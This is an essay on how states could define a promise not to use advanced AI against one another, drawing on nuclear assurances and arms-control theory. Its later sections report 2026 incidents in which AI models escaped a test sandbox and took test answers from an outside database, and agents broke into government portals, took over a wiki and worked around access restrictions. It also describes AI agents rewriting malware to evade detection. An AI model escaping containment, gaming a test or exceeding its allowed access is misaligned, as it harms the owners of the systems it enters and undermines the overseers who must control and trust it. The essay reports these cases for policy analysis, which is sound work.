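# Defining what counts as using advanced AI against another state

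## Why a promise not to use AI is harder to define than a nuclear one

An AI non-use assurance is a state's promise not to use advanced artificial intelligence (AI) against another state. The idea comes from nuclear diplomacy, where states with nuclear weapons have for decades promised not to use them against states that have none. It is relevant to AI because several AI governance proposals would limit who may build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A country that agrees not to develop frontier AI grows weaker relative to the countries that continue, and it may reasonably want something in return, such as a promise that those countries will not use their AI against it. The state that gives the promise is the assurer, and the state it protects is the recipient.

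### The bargain

Giving up frontier AI would in practice mean accepting a limit on how AI is developed. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a limit on the computing power used to train a system, and notes that AI below the limit would keep improving as training data and algorithms get better. A state that forgoes frontier development would therefore still have AI, but not the best AI, and how much that matters depends on the size of the gap. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A country that stopped while others continued could expect to fall much further behind than that.

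The best-developed proposals offer such a country something other than safety. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a scheme modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 treaty under which most states renounced nuclear weapons. As an inducement, only states whose regulation of AI passes international inspection may import the most advanced AI chips. Belfield accepts that critics may object to the scheme, as they do to the NPT, for unfairly dividing the world into states that may hold a dangerous capability and states that may not. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also borrows from the NPT. Its first article follows the nuclear powers' promise not to transfer their weapons, and commits members to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to stop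 outsiders from developing AI far beyond human ability.

Neither borrowing from nuclear diplomacy addresses the protection that states without the bomb wanted from it. Some made protection a condition of forgoing nuclear weapons, as Ukraine did before it gave up the Soviet weapons on its soil under the Budapest Memorandum of 1994.

Security assurances come in two forms. NTI's *Proposed Internationally Legally Binding Negative Security Assurances* defines a negative security assurance as a nuclear-weapon state's promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against a state without them. In a positive security assurance, the nuclear powers promise immediate assistance, in accordance with the UN Charter, to a non-nuclear state that suffers nuclear aggression or the threat of it. China reaffirmed both in April 1995.

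A promise not to use AI against another state is a negative assurance. A positive assurance would be a promise to help, for example by sending cyber defenders if a third country's AI attacks the recipient's power grid. The parties would still have to define which attacks trigger that help.

### What the nuclear promise names

In *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025), China unconditionally pledges "not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against nonnuclear-weapon states" and extends the promise to nuclear-weapon-free zones. The pledge can be short because international law has a workable account of what "nuclear weapons" means.

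The 1967 *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America (Tlatelolco Treaty)* set up the first nuclear-weapon-free zone in an inhabited region. Article 5 defines a nuclear weapon as a device that is "capable of releasing nuclear energy in an uncontrolled manner" and has "a group of characteristics that are appropriate for use for warlike purposes". The definition excludes the missile or aircraft that carries the device if it is separable from the device.

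The treaty can distinguish nuclear weapons from peaceful uses of nuclear energy mostly by physics. A reactor releases nuclear energy under control and a bomb does not, so a country can run power stations, as Article 17 entitles it to, without coming near the definition of a weapon. Physics could not settle one case, because Article 18 allows nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, even with devices similar to those in weapons. To tell a permitted explosion from a forbidden one, the treaty relies on its purpose and requires the state to give notice of the device, its origin, the place and the aim. The whole problem of defining a promise not to use AI resembles this one case, where the technology alone doesn't show whether a use is permitted.

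The use of a nuclear weapon is as easy to identify as the weapon itself. A detonation happens at one place and one moment, shakes the ground and releases radioactive particles. The monitoring network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is designed to detect these traces, and the Chinese white paper lists among China's contributions stations that detect radionuclides, seismic waves and very low-frequency sound. A government accused of breaking its pledge could dispute whose bomb it was or who had started the war, but it could hardly deny that a nuclear explosion had happened or claim that the explosion was only partly nuclear.

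### Where the nuclear promise blurs

The words "threaten to use" are less clear, even for nuclear weapons. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, held that whether a signalled intention to use force amounts to a threat "depends on various factors". It added that a threat is illegal wherever the use itself would be, a passage cited by the European Leadership Network (2023), a London think tank. This leaves much open about which signals count as threats. Nuclear deterrence is by design a standing, conditional threat, while the Soviet warnings to Britain, France and Israel during the Suez crisis of 1956 and Russia's warnings to NATO in 2022 were more direct.

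Some NPT members condemn every nuclear threat, while others defend threats they regard as defensive. Vieluf and Malhotra, in *The NPT needs a common understanding of "nuclear threats"*, argue that members need to start discussing whether anyone can tell defensive threats from offensive ones.

States that make such promises also write in exceptions. The United States first gave its negative assurance in 1978. According to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, when the United States reaffirmed the promise in 1995 it kept open the option of nuclear use against a non-nuclear state "in association or alliance with" a nuclear one, and in 2018 it reserved the right to amend the promise if non-nuclear technologies for strategic attack, including cyber capabilities, evolved and spread far enough to warrant it. In August 2026 senior American defence officials said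 the policy on when nuclear weapons could be used would not change. The Arms Control Association (2026) notes that this policy includes the possibility of first use in an emergency, in response to a non-nuclear strategic attack on the United States or its allies.

Non-nuclear states have long pressed for firmer assurances and have not obtained them. At the NPT review conference in spring 2026, a late draft of the outcome document dropped or softened the stronger language on legally binding negative assurances, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*. The conference ended without agreement on any document, Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*.

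The nuclear pledge is much less clear than its wording suggests, but these disputes are about threats, exceptions and legal force. The parties do not dispute what a nuclear weapon is or how to tell that one has gone off. With AI, the first disputes are over what counts as advanced AI and how to tell that it has been used.

### A technology without a bomb

Economists call a technology general-purpose when it spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving, and leads to further inventions in the fields that adopt it. Steam power and electricity are the usual examples. Nearly everything an army, a ministry or a bank does depends on electricity, so no government could sensibly promise never to use it against another state, and AI is moving towards the same position.

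Dodge and Hochberg (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that the same model can write a legal brief in the morning, compose a phishing campaign (fraudulent messages that trick people into handing over passwords) at noon and help design a protein in the evening, and an inspector checking the equipment would notice no change. They disclose that the AI system Claude wrote most of this part of their article, which does not weaken the example.

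They object to arms control that relies on counts and caps, and they call it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons. Much of their case against verifying limits doesn't apply to a non-use assurance, which lets the assurer keep every model it has. But the observation about the three tasks still raises a problem for such an assurance. If the same systems do both lawful and hostile work, the promise has to cover what the assurer does with them as well as name them.

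The recipient's half of the bargain is much easier to define, because computing power and chips can be counted. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study chips with built-in mechanisms that could verify or enforce rules about their use. They concede that any technical threshold will be imperfect, but note that American export controls already define an AI chip for legal purposes. After that definition was revised in October 2023, legal ways around the controls gave way to widespread smuggling, which is a failure of enforcement rather than of the definition. Hostile use has no comparable unit. A chip might one day be able to block a forbidden task, but the parties would first have to agree on how to describe that task.

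An act can also involve AI to varying degrees. In a case that Dodge and Hochberg cite, the AI company Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding tool to carry out 80 to 90 percent of an espionage campaign, which targeted about thirty organisations and succeeded in about four cases. Few people would hesitate to call this a use of AI, but it is less clear whether the term covers a break-in by human hackers whose software an AI system had helped to write two years before.

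AI also differs from nuclear weapons in who owns it. States hold nuclear weapons, while companies build most frontier AI and sell it widely. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), which examines how the United States could reassure its rivals about powerful AI, argues that this difference matters less than it seems. Governments can buy what they need from these companies. The Pentagon, for example, has made awards to four AI companies with a ceiling of $200 million. Foreign governments may also assume that companies and their home government are closer than they are. Patell and Guest note that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program beat the best human players of the board game Go, as an extension of American state power. A promise that binds only a government's own soldiers and civil servants will do little to reassure a state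 that thinks this way.

### Six candidate acts

If the promise cannot rest on an object, it needs acts. Six are serious candidates:

- Cyberattack: breaking into, disrupting or damaging another state's computer systems.
- Autonomous weapons: using weapons that select and strike targets without a human decision on each one.
- Influence operations: covert or deceptive efforts to sway another country's public, officials or elections.
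- Economic coercion: using trade, finance or access to technology, AI itself included, to force a government's hand.
- Intelligence collection: spying on another state, whether through intercepted messages, satellite images or stolen files.
- Strategic planning: asking AI how best to defeat, outbargain or isolate another state, which produces nothing visible until somebody follows the advice.

The first three resemble what people usually fear from a hostile power with superior AI. Patell and Guest say that sole possession of powerful AI might allow, among other things, new "wonder weapons", devastating cyberattacks and expertly designed influence campaigns. The last three fit less easily, because governments, even allied ones, routinely spy on, plan against and put economic pressure on one another, mostly without AI.

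Two of these everyday practices, economic pressure and spying, would also help enforce the bargain. Belfield's scheme would punish states that break the rules by cutting off their supply of chips. Aarne and Petrie expect governments to have their intelligence agencies look for secret data centres and other violations. A state that gave an assurance against all AI-assisted spying on the recipient could not use AI to check whether the recipient had kept its own side of the bargain.

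### What states have promised so far

As of 2026, no state is publicly known to have given or been offered an AI non-use assurance, although a confidential or little-noticed one may exist. The closest wording comes from Patell and Guest, who suggest, as one option, that the American government could vow to use powerful AI only in ways that do not undermine other countries' sovereignty. The vow would be aimed at rivals who might start a preventive war for fear that the United States was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could get its way against everyone and keep doing so. Patell and Guest want to rule out an attack on a rival's survival as a state. A country that has agreed to stay behind in AI is a different audience, and might well want protection from much less serious harms too.

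Official statements touch on this subject without addressing it directly. In May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the Chinese and American presidents had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The announcement covered developing and governing the technology but included no promise about its use.

All five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises have affirmed that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons, and India and Pakistan have issued similar statements, according to the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations*. These commitments, like American and Chinese statements on human control of AI more broadly, specify who makes a decision, but not which states AI may be used against. A government could keep a person in charge of every launch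 and still point AI-guided missiles at a state it had promised not to use AI against.

The Rome Declaration of July 2026 goes further in substance. It calls for a treaty against the "reckless" integration of AI into nuclear operations and recognises a need to prevent the malicious use of AI in cyber operations and in attacks on critical nuclear infrastructure. But Nobel laureates and policy experts issued it at a meeting convened by the Vatican, and it binds no government. When world leaders discussed AI at the United Nations that September, they called for pacing, coordination and capacity-building, according to Aguirre (2026) in *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Those aims concern AI development, and a state could pursue all of them while using its existing AI against a neighbour.

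Anyone drafting an AI non-use assurance would therefore have little official language to copy. They would have to decide which of the six acts to cover, and how mild a form of each, and weigh that coverage against the freedom of action the assurer would lose with every addition. A powerful state that finds a promise too broad can refuse to give it, or can add so many exceptions that the recipient has little left to rely on.

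## When an act counts as done with AI

A promise not to use AI against another state covers only acts done with AI, so whoever drafts it has to decide how large a part AI must play. Suppose the assurer fires missiles at the recipient's main port. AI could have contributed in at least five ways, listed here from the most direct to the most remote:

1. AI carries out the act. A commander orders the port closed by morning. AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through many steps on their own, pick the piers, program the missiles and launch them, and no officer reviews the plan.
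2. AI selects the target or the method. Officers have already decided to hit the port. An AI system chooses the fuel terminal over the cranes and plots a route around the radar, and an officer approves the launch.
3. AI advises a human who decides. A minister asks an AI system to compare a strike with a blockade, reads that a strike would work faster, and orders one. Officers plan it by hand.
4. AI designed the weapon or tool earlier. An AI system wrote the missile's guidance software two years ago. People choose the target and fire, and nobody consults AI on the day.
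5. AI made the state richer or more capable. AI raised productivity and tax revenue, and the extra money bought missiles that people designed, aimed and fired.

The damage to the port could be the same in all five cases. Almost everyone would call the strike an AI attack if AI agents planned and launched it, but almost no one would if AI only helped pay for the missiles. People will disagree about the cases in between.

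Real operations often mix these degrees. In a single operation, AI could build the tools and carry out the break-in while a person decided whom to attack. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking espionage operator who targeted Ukrainian and other European governments. AI agents checked whether security products had detected the operator's malware and, if so, rewrote it until it went undetected. In most of the cyber operations the company describes, AI did the work directly or coordinated it, while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

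### Three rules for where to stop

One possible test is the but-for rule from the law of causation, under which an act counts as done with AI if it would not have happened without AI. This rule fails in the plainest case. Suppose AI agents plan and launch the strike on the port while a naval crew stands by, ready to do the same if the software fails. The strike would have happened anyway, so it does not count. Yet the rule does count a strike that people designed, planned and fired if the state could not have afforded the missiles without AI-driven growth. The answer also depends on how we describe the act. If AI moved the aim from the cranes to the fuel terminal, AI was necessary for an attack on the fuel terminal but not for an attack on the port.

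Under a substantial-difference rule, an act counts if AI made it much faster, larger or more harmful, even if some version of it would have happened anyway. Anthropic already tries to measure something like this with "uplift", which it defines as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, looking at speed, scale and depth. The measure suits the extortion gangs in its report, which were searching the internet for weakly protected networks before they had AI. A but-for rule would tend not to count their attacks for that reason. With AI agents doing nearly all the work, a suspected affiliate of the ShinyHunters criminal collective copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 corporate customers of a software company in about 34 hours.

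The substantial-difference rule covers too much when AI makes a large but innocuous contribution. For example, an AI weather model that fishermen and airlines also use might predict a two-hour gap in the clouds over the port, and the strike might succeed only because officers time it for that gap. The forecast would make a substantial difference, but a promise that covered this strike would cover almost any military operation planned with a modern weather service. The stand-by crew is also a problem for this rule, because if "difference" is measured against what people would have done instead, the agents may have made none. Drafters would have to add that an act always counts when AI carries it out.

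Under a no-approval rule, an act counts if AI carried it out without human approval of each step, whatever the consequences. The parties would have to agree on what a step is. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that chose and hit a target by itself but relied on a map drawn by a human. A person authorised that strike if drawing the map counts as approving every target inside it, but not if each target needs its own approval.

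Even with an agreed meaning of "step", the no-approval rule gives the wrong result in some cases. Suppose an AI system plans a strike with three hundred missiles, and an officer clicks "approve" for each one without the time or knowledge to question any of them. Under the rule, the strike doesn't count as done with AI because a person approved each step, even though AI decided nearly everything about it. The problem is most acute with military software that recommends targets.

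### Weapons that AI designed

AI may also have contributed long before the act. Patell and Guest expect powerful AI to speed up science and engineering, and they point out that a state could use the resulting technologies against others without depending on the AI itself. An assurer could switch off all its models before attacking and still win with a weapon that no human team could have designed. A technical guarantee against hostile use might therefore have to cover what AI helps to invent as well as what it does. Patell and Guest warn that such a broad guarantee could stop AI from assisting with useful research that also has military applications.

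Modest versions of this already exist. Anthropic found a cell in northern Yemen running three rocket and missile programmes, one for a ballistic missile intended to fly more than 2,000 kilometres. According to the company's account, quoted in Schneier's *Using AI for Weapons Development* (2026), the cell used Anthropic's coding tool in place of human engineers to write the software that steers and stabilises a vehicle in flight. Its members ran several copies of the model at once, using one for coding, another for research and a third for code review. They also test-fired a guided rocket, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

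Once the software is finished, such a rocket presumably needs no further help from the model. Under a no-approval rule, its launch would never count, because people fire it. Under a but-for rule, the answer would depend on whether the cell could have found human engineers, which an outsider is unlikely to know.

Governments design hardware with AI too. In June 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, announced a proof-of-concept flight test vehicle called Aires Tide. NNSA (2026) described it as developed using AI, high-performance computing and additive manufacturing (3D printing). Sandia National Laboratories, which built the vehicle, called it "AI-designed" in its announcement, *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests*. If Aires Tide were a weapon, the choice of description could decide whether a promise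 about AI-designed weapons covered it. Such ambiguous cases can also arise within months. Aerospace Testing International reports that researchers designed, built and tested the vehicle between October 2025 and March 2026.

Existing American rules do little to settle when an act counts as done with AI. Patell and Guest note that AI-derived weapons may strictly fall outside Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, since a missile designed by AI need not have any autonomy. They also expect that the weapons most worrying to rivals may fall under Special Access Programs, the Pentagon's protocols for its most sensitive secrets. They suggest, among other things, that the Pentagon affirm that it would use AI-derived weapons from these programmes only to respond to aggression.

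A promise never to use AI-derived weapons would be a real commitment about AI at the design stage, but the recipient would have to trust the assurer to say which weapons it covered. The promise would also get broader every year as engineers hand more of their work to AI, and it would eventually rule out most new weapons.

### What "advanced" could mean

Drafters can narrow the problem by limiting the promise to *advanced* AI, which would leave out spam filters and spelling checkers. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) shows how much definitions of frontier AI vary. Some use training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a system. Others use capability, sometimes combined with risk, so that a model counts if it could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Still others compare a system with other systems, such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of the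 2024 Seoul summit, which cover systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones.

Compute is the easiest of these to measure, but a fixed threshold goes out of date. The computation used in notable frontier training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). If that continued for three years, the largest run would use about ninety times as much compute as today's largest. With a threshold set at the size of today's largest run, ordinary commercial systems would cross it, and the promise would cover uses nobody intended.

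Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took roughly 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train. At the slowest rate, a developer could match it three years later with a twenty-seventh as much compute, or about 8 × 10²³ operations. If the promise covered only systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the assurer could use the newer model against the recipient without breaking the promise.

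*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes three more ways around a training threshold. A developer can use extra compute when the system runs, pass a large model's abilities on to a small one (distillation), or adapt an existing model, which typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used to train it originally. Distillation matters most for a non-use promise, because the assurer keeps its large models and could use them to train a small one that stays below the threshold.

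In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that inspectors can monitor training compute in the near term, because a large training run is fairly visible: it needs chips, power and coordination. He doesn't think compute can serve as a permanent proxy for capability. His argument therefore helps with the recipient's half of the bargain much more than with the assurer's.

Regulators update thresholds as they become outdated. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission revise its compute threshold without full parliamentary approval, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). Two states with a non-use promise have no such body above them. Unless they created one, they would have to renegotiate their agreement for every revision, and the assurer would have little reason to accept a stricter threshold.

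A threshold based on tested capability, such as the ability to break into a well-defended network unaided, would cover the small distilled model. But both sides would have to trust the tests, which would be run on systems that the assurer may want to keep secret. A fixed threshold would also become too broad over time, because nearly all AI will count as "advanced" once cheap, widely available software can pass the test.

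Defining advanced AI by its distance from the frontier avoids this, because the threshold moves as the frontier advances. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) covers general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly covers models that outperform every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. These definitions suit auditors who want to concentrate on the newest systems, but they suit the recipient badly, because the assurer would be free to use a thirteen-month-old model against a country that stopped developing frontier AI five years ago.

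The recipient should worry about the gap between the assurer's AI and its own. The parties could therefore define "advanced" AI as any AI above the limit the recipient has agreed to. They would already have negotiated that limit, and the assurer would be promising not to use AI against the recipient that the recipient is barred from building. To close the distillation loophole, they would have to count the large model's training as part of the small model's. This definition would still leave the problem of AI-designed weapons.

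### Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone"

A threshold settles which systems count, but an outsider may still be unable to tell what those systems are doing. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) gives a systematic account of why some technologies lend themselves to arms control and others do not. It notes that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses but varies along two dimensions.

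Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use of a technology from civilian use. It depends on the technology's physical features, whether its military and civilian versions are developed separately, how states deploy them, and how fast a state can convert one into the other. Integration is how widely and deeply the technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy. When distinguishability is low, cheating is hard to detect, so the other side wants closer inspections. Those inspections are dangerous to allow if integration is also high, because an inspector checking one thing will see many others.

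To test this, Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 technologies that states have armed themselves with in the modern era. Some changed character over time, so the list yielded 29 cases.

| Military and civilian use | Integration | Cases | Examples | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Low | 2 | Long-range rockets from 1970, space technology until 1970 | Agreements, with few obstacles from the technology itself |
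| Hard to tell apart | Low | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology | Agreements in some cases, with a narrow scope or intrusive inspections |
| Easy to tell apart | High | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Agreements in many cases, checked by intelligence services or limited inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | High | 5 | Cyber weapons, recent drones, space technology since 1970 | Almost no agreements (the "dead zone") |

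The one agreement in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

Rockets illustrate the theory. When the superpowers discussed a freeze on missiles in 1964, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its space programme and its military. The United States asked for extensive inspections, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s military missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known open sites. American analysts could now tell them apart, so the United States stopped asking for inspections and the two countries agreed limits. By contrast, a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock to sabotage it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

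Vaynman and Volpe coded the cases themselves, and two of their four groups are very small. Changes within a single technology are better evidence than the totals, because the rivals stayed the same while the rockets and satellites changed. But relations between those rivals also changed, and Vaynman and Volpe deliberately leave such political factors out of their theory.

AI is not among the 29 cases. Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that can only support or improve weapons, such as electricity, and said that states gain little from limiting those anyway. Their view of AI is therefore a prediction from the theory. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), they place AI in the dead zone. They argue that military and civilian AI look almost identical from outside, and that checking which is which would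 expose algorithms, training data and patterns of deployment that no state wants a rival to see.

Vaynman and Volpe also expect AI to make other weapons harder to recognise. An autonomous warship needs no crew quarters, and a cargo ship with AI navigation could carry missiles. They think this can be avoided, and propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would require military AI to carry digital watermarks, run on distinct hardware or keep to isolated networks. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) gives some reason to think this is possible. It finds that outsiders' ability to tell military from civilian intentions depends on a model's inputs, capabilities, uses and deployment, so those intentions may be easier to identify in some cases than in others.

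The theory is mainly about limits on what states possess, whereas a non-use promise restricts what they do. Vaynman and Volpe recommend managing behaviour when a technology falls in the dead zone. Other states would watch for the effects of actions and accept that they can respond only after the damage is done. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 worked similarly. Chemical and biological weapons technology was hard to tell from civilian technology, so governments restricted only the most observable act, using such weapons on the battlefield.

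A promise about behaviour becomes hard to verify when a breach depends on whether AI was behind the act. A soldier who breathes poison gas can tell what kind of weapon was used, but the wreckage of a port does not show whether an officer or an AI system chose the fuel terminal as a target. Watermarks inside the computers of the state that made the promise would do little to help investigators who have only the wreckage.

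### The everything-or-nothing argument

These difficulties combine into an argument that no promise about using AI can work. It extends to use the objection that Dodge and Hochberg raise against limits on AI development:

1. A promise not to use a particular means needs a separable means. The parties must be able to tell acts done with it from acts done without it.
2. AI is entering nearly everything that states do.
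3. Before long, then, almost every hostile act will involve some AI. If any involvement counts, the promise covers everything the assurer might do to the recipient, from an invasion to a customs dispute. If incidental involvement does not count, the assurer can call the AI in any act incidental, and the promise covers nothing.

The premise that AI is spreading is hard to dispute. Aires Tide came out of the Genesis Mission, which the White House launched in November 2025 to speed up scientific discovery with AI. According to NASA, the mission has since expanded to more than 15 federal agencies. Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* reports that the programme also applies AI to nuclear weapons work.

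The premise about separability is weaker than it looks, because people can judge how much a means mattered even when it is not a distinct object like a bomb. Courts regularly decide whether a driver's drinking contributed enough to a crash to count as a cause. Similarly, AI can be present in every act and still matter far more in some than in others. A drafter can therefore try to set a standard between "any involvement" and "no involvement", using a capability threshold, a decisive-contribution rule, or a limit to acts that AI agents carry out.

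A capability threshold excludes many trivial cases, such as the weather forecast, because the model behind it is not general-purpose. But a general who asks the newest frontier model to proofread an order has used advanced AI by any definition, and a threshold gives no reason to exclude that order. A threshold can't answer the argument alone because it doesn't specify what role the AI must play in the act.

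A decisive-contribution rule, a stricter version of the substantial-difference rule, would exclude the proofreading. It also fits the recipient's fear of harm that an assurer could not have done without superior AI. But the recipient would have little evidence that AI was decisive. Anthropic could estimate uplift because it could see how people had used its models, while the recipient would see only the damage, such as a burning port. The comparison will also get harder, because once a navy has planned every operation with AI for ten years, nobody will know what its officers could have managed alone. The parties could require the assurer to prove that AI was not decisive, but few states would open their military planning to a foreign government to do so.

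Limiting the promise to acts that AI agents carry out is the best of the three replies. Whether an agent or a person did the work is a question of fact, and answering it does not require imagining a world without AI. Outsiders can sometimes see signs that an agent did it. Dodge and Hochberg note that in the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025, the model made thousands of requests at its peak, often several per second. Ordinary automated scripts are also fast, so speed alone proves little, but the victim would at least know what to look for.

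An obvious way for the assurer to evade this limit is to have an officer click "approve" at the end of the chain. Drafters could make that harder by counting an act as the agents' own unless a person had enough time and information to refuse. They would also have to expect the promise to cover more acts as agents take over more work. AI already executed or coordinated most of the cyber operations that Anthropic described in September 2026. If governments start using AI the same way, a promise limited to agents could soon cover most hacking by states, and the everything-or-nothing argument would be correct for that one field.

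The argument therefore defeats a bare promise "not to use AI", but not one limited to acts that agents carry out with systems beyond the recipient's own limit. That narrower promise doesn't cover AI-designed weapons or AI-written strategy, which may be much of what the recipient feared. To be protected from those, the recipient would have to ask for a promise that names the weapon or the harm without mentioning AI.

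## When an act counts as directed against another state

Two states that agree on which AI systems count, and how large a part AI must play, still have to define what it means to use AI "against" another state. The recipient might worry that the assurer could use AI to harm it deliberately, harm it by accident, or threaten it. It might also worry that the assurer could have AI so much better than its own that it would give way in every dispute, even without a threat.

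### Possession and threats

A non-use promise can't cover possession, because under the bargain the state making the promise keeps its frontier AI. Possession alone can still be dangerous, since the preventive war that Patell and Guest want to avert could start over a decisive advantage that AI may never provide. Their suggested vow covers only how the United States would use powerful AI. They treat keeping AI power balanced between countries, or not building superintelligence, as strategies separate from the vow.

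A recipient that fears the capability itself needs one of those strategies, which limit what the assurer builds. Its fear may be reasonable. Patell and Guest point out that a government's intentions can change when its leaders do, and that a rival may expect those intentions to turn aggressive as the government nears dominance.

Threats are easier to cover. Suppose the assurer's foreign minister tells the recipient that its main port will stop working unless it signs a fisheries treaty. If the promise covers only the attack on the port, the assurer can get the treaty without breaking its word. The International Court of Justice treats a threat of force as illegal wherever the use of that force would be illegal. The promise should follow the same rule and count a threat to commit a covered act as a covered act itself. The assurer loses little by accepting this, since it has already promised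 not to commit the act. A threat to cut off AI services that the recipient depends on would count only if the promise also covered cutting them off.

Demonstrations are harder to classify. The assurer might publicise an exercise in which its AI agents shut down a replica of the recipient's power grid. During a dispute, that would work much like mobilising troops, which Patell and Guest give as an example of how a state signals its resolve. But the assurer might also publish test results showing that its newest model can break into industrial control systems, and every country would learn the same thing from them. A workable rule would count a demonstration as a threat when the assurer ties it to a demand on the recipient, openly or by obvious implication. If the rule didn't require that link, announcing a better model would be a breach.

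### The accidents of 2026

In 2026 AI agents belonging to two American companies repeatedly acted on outside systems without being told to. In July OpenAI (2026) disclosed what it called an unprecedented cyber incident, in which its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The company was testing the models' hacking ability, with some of their safeguards reduced, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and took the answers to the test from Hugging Face's production database.

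The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. One victim was a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. The models extracted its credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.

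The case closest to a non-use promise happened in Australia, where on 18 June an OpenAI model researching the cost of public healthcare got into non-public parts of a government portal for Medicare statistics. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), OpenAI said the model had accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called it a "hack" and said the model had also written files to an internal server. Both agreed there was no evidence that it had accessed patients' records. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) puts the number of Australian government systems reached at four.

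Thousands of OpenAI agents took over DSEwiki, a German site for programmers that anyone can edit, and left about 18,000 messages there, according to Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026) and The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). CP24's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) reports that the agents had turned the site into a bulletin board for other agents. A European Commission spokesman spoke of a loss of control over AI agents.

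Some of the systems belonged to the companies' own government. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes models that ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites and worked around access restrictions, in some cases on American federal, state and local government sites. Anthropic judged the impact minimal. Curi, Caputo and Fried report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (2026) that the White House's AI task force called the same events "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". A State Department official told them that a model had submitted 20 visa applications, that the department had processed none, and that nobody had compromised its systems.

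None of these company incidents was a use of AI by the United States against another state. Private companies ran the agents for their own purposes, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that a government directed the agents or wanted the results. Other governments directed their responses at the companies. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Albanese criticised OpenAI's response. The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether the summer breaches had hit organisations in the EU, and it is preparing formal investigations of both under the AI Act, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

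### Where an accident ends

A recipient could still ask for a promise that covers accidents. Losing its records harms a hospital even if nobody intended it, and a government that did intend the harm could blame the AI agent. But no assurer can honestly promise that its AI will never misbehave. Judging by the record of 2026, it would break such a promise within months, and the recipient would then have to either treat a stray web form as a hostile act or get used to breaches.

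A better solution is to treat accidents separately, by requiring a state that causes one to stop the activity, tell the other state and repair the damage. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and risk a nuclear war.

The Australian case shows why the duty to report needs a deadline and a named contact. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI found the June activity in mid-August and emailed a report on 10 September, 84 days after the activity happened, to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. The agency alerted Australia's signals intelligence directorate five days later. In October the White House told AI companies that reporting such incidents immediately was "not optional", though Curi and colleagues note that it named no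 penalty.

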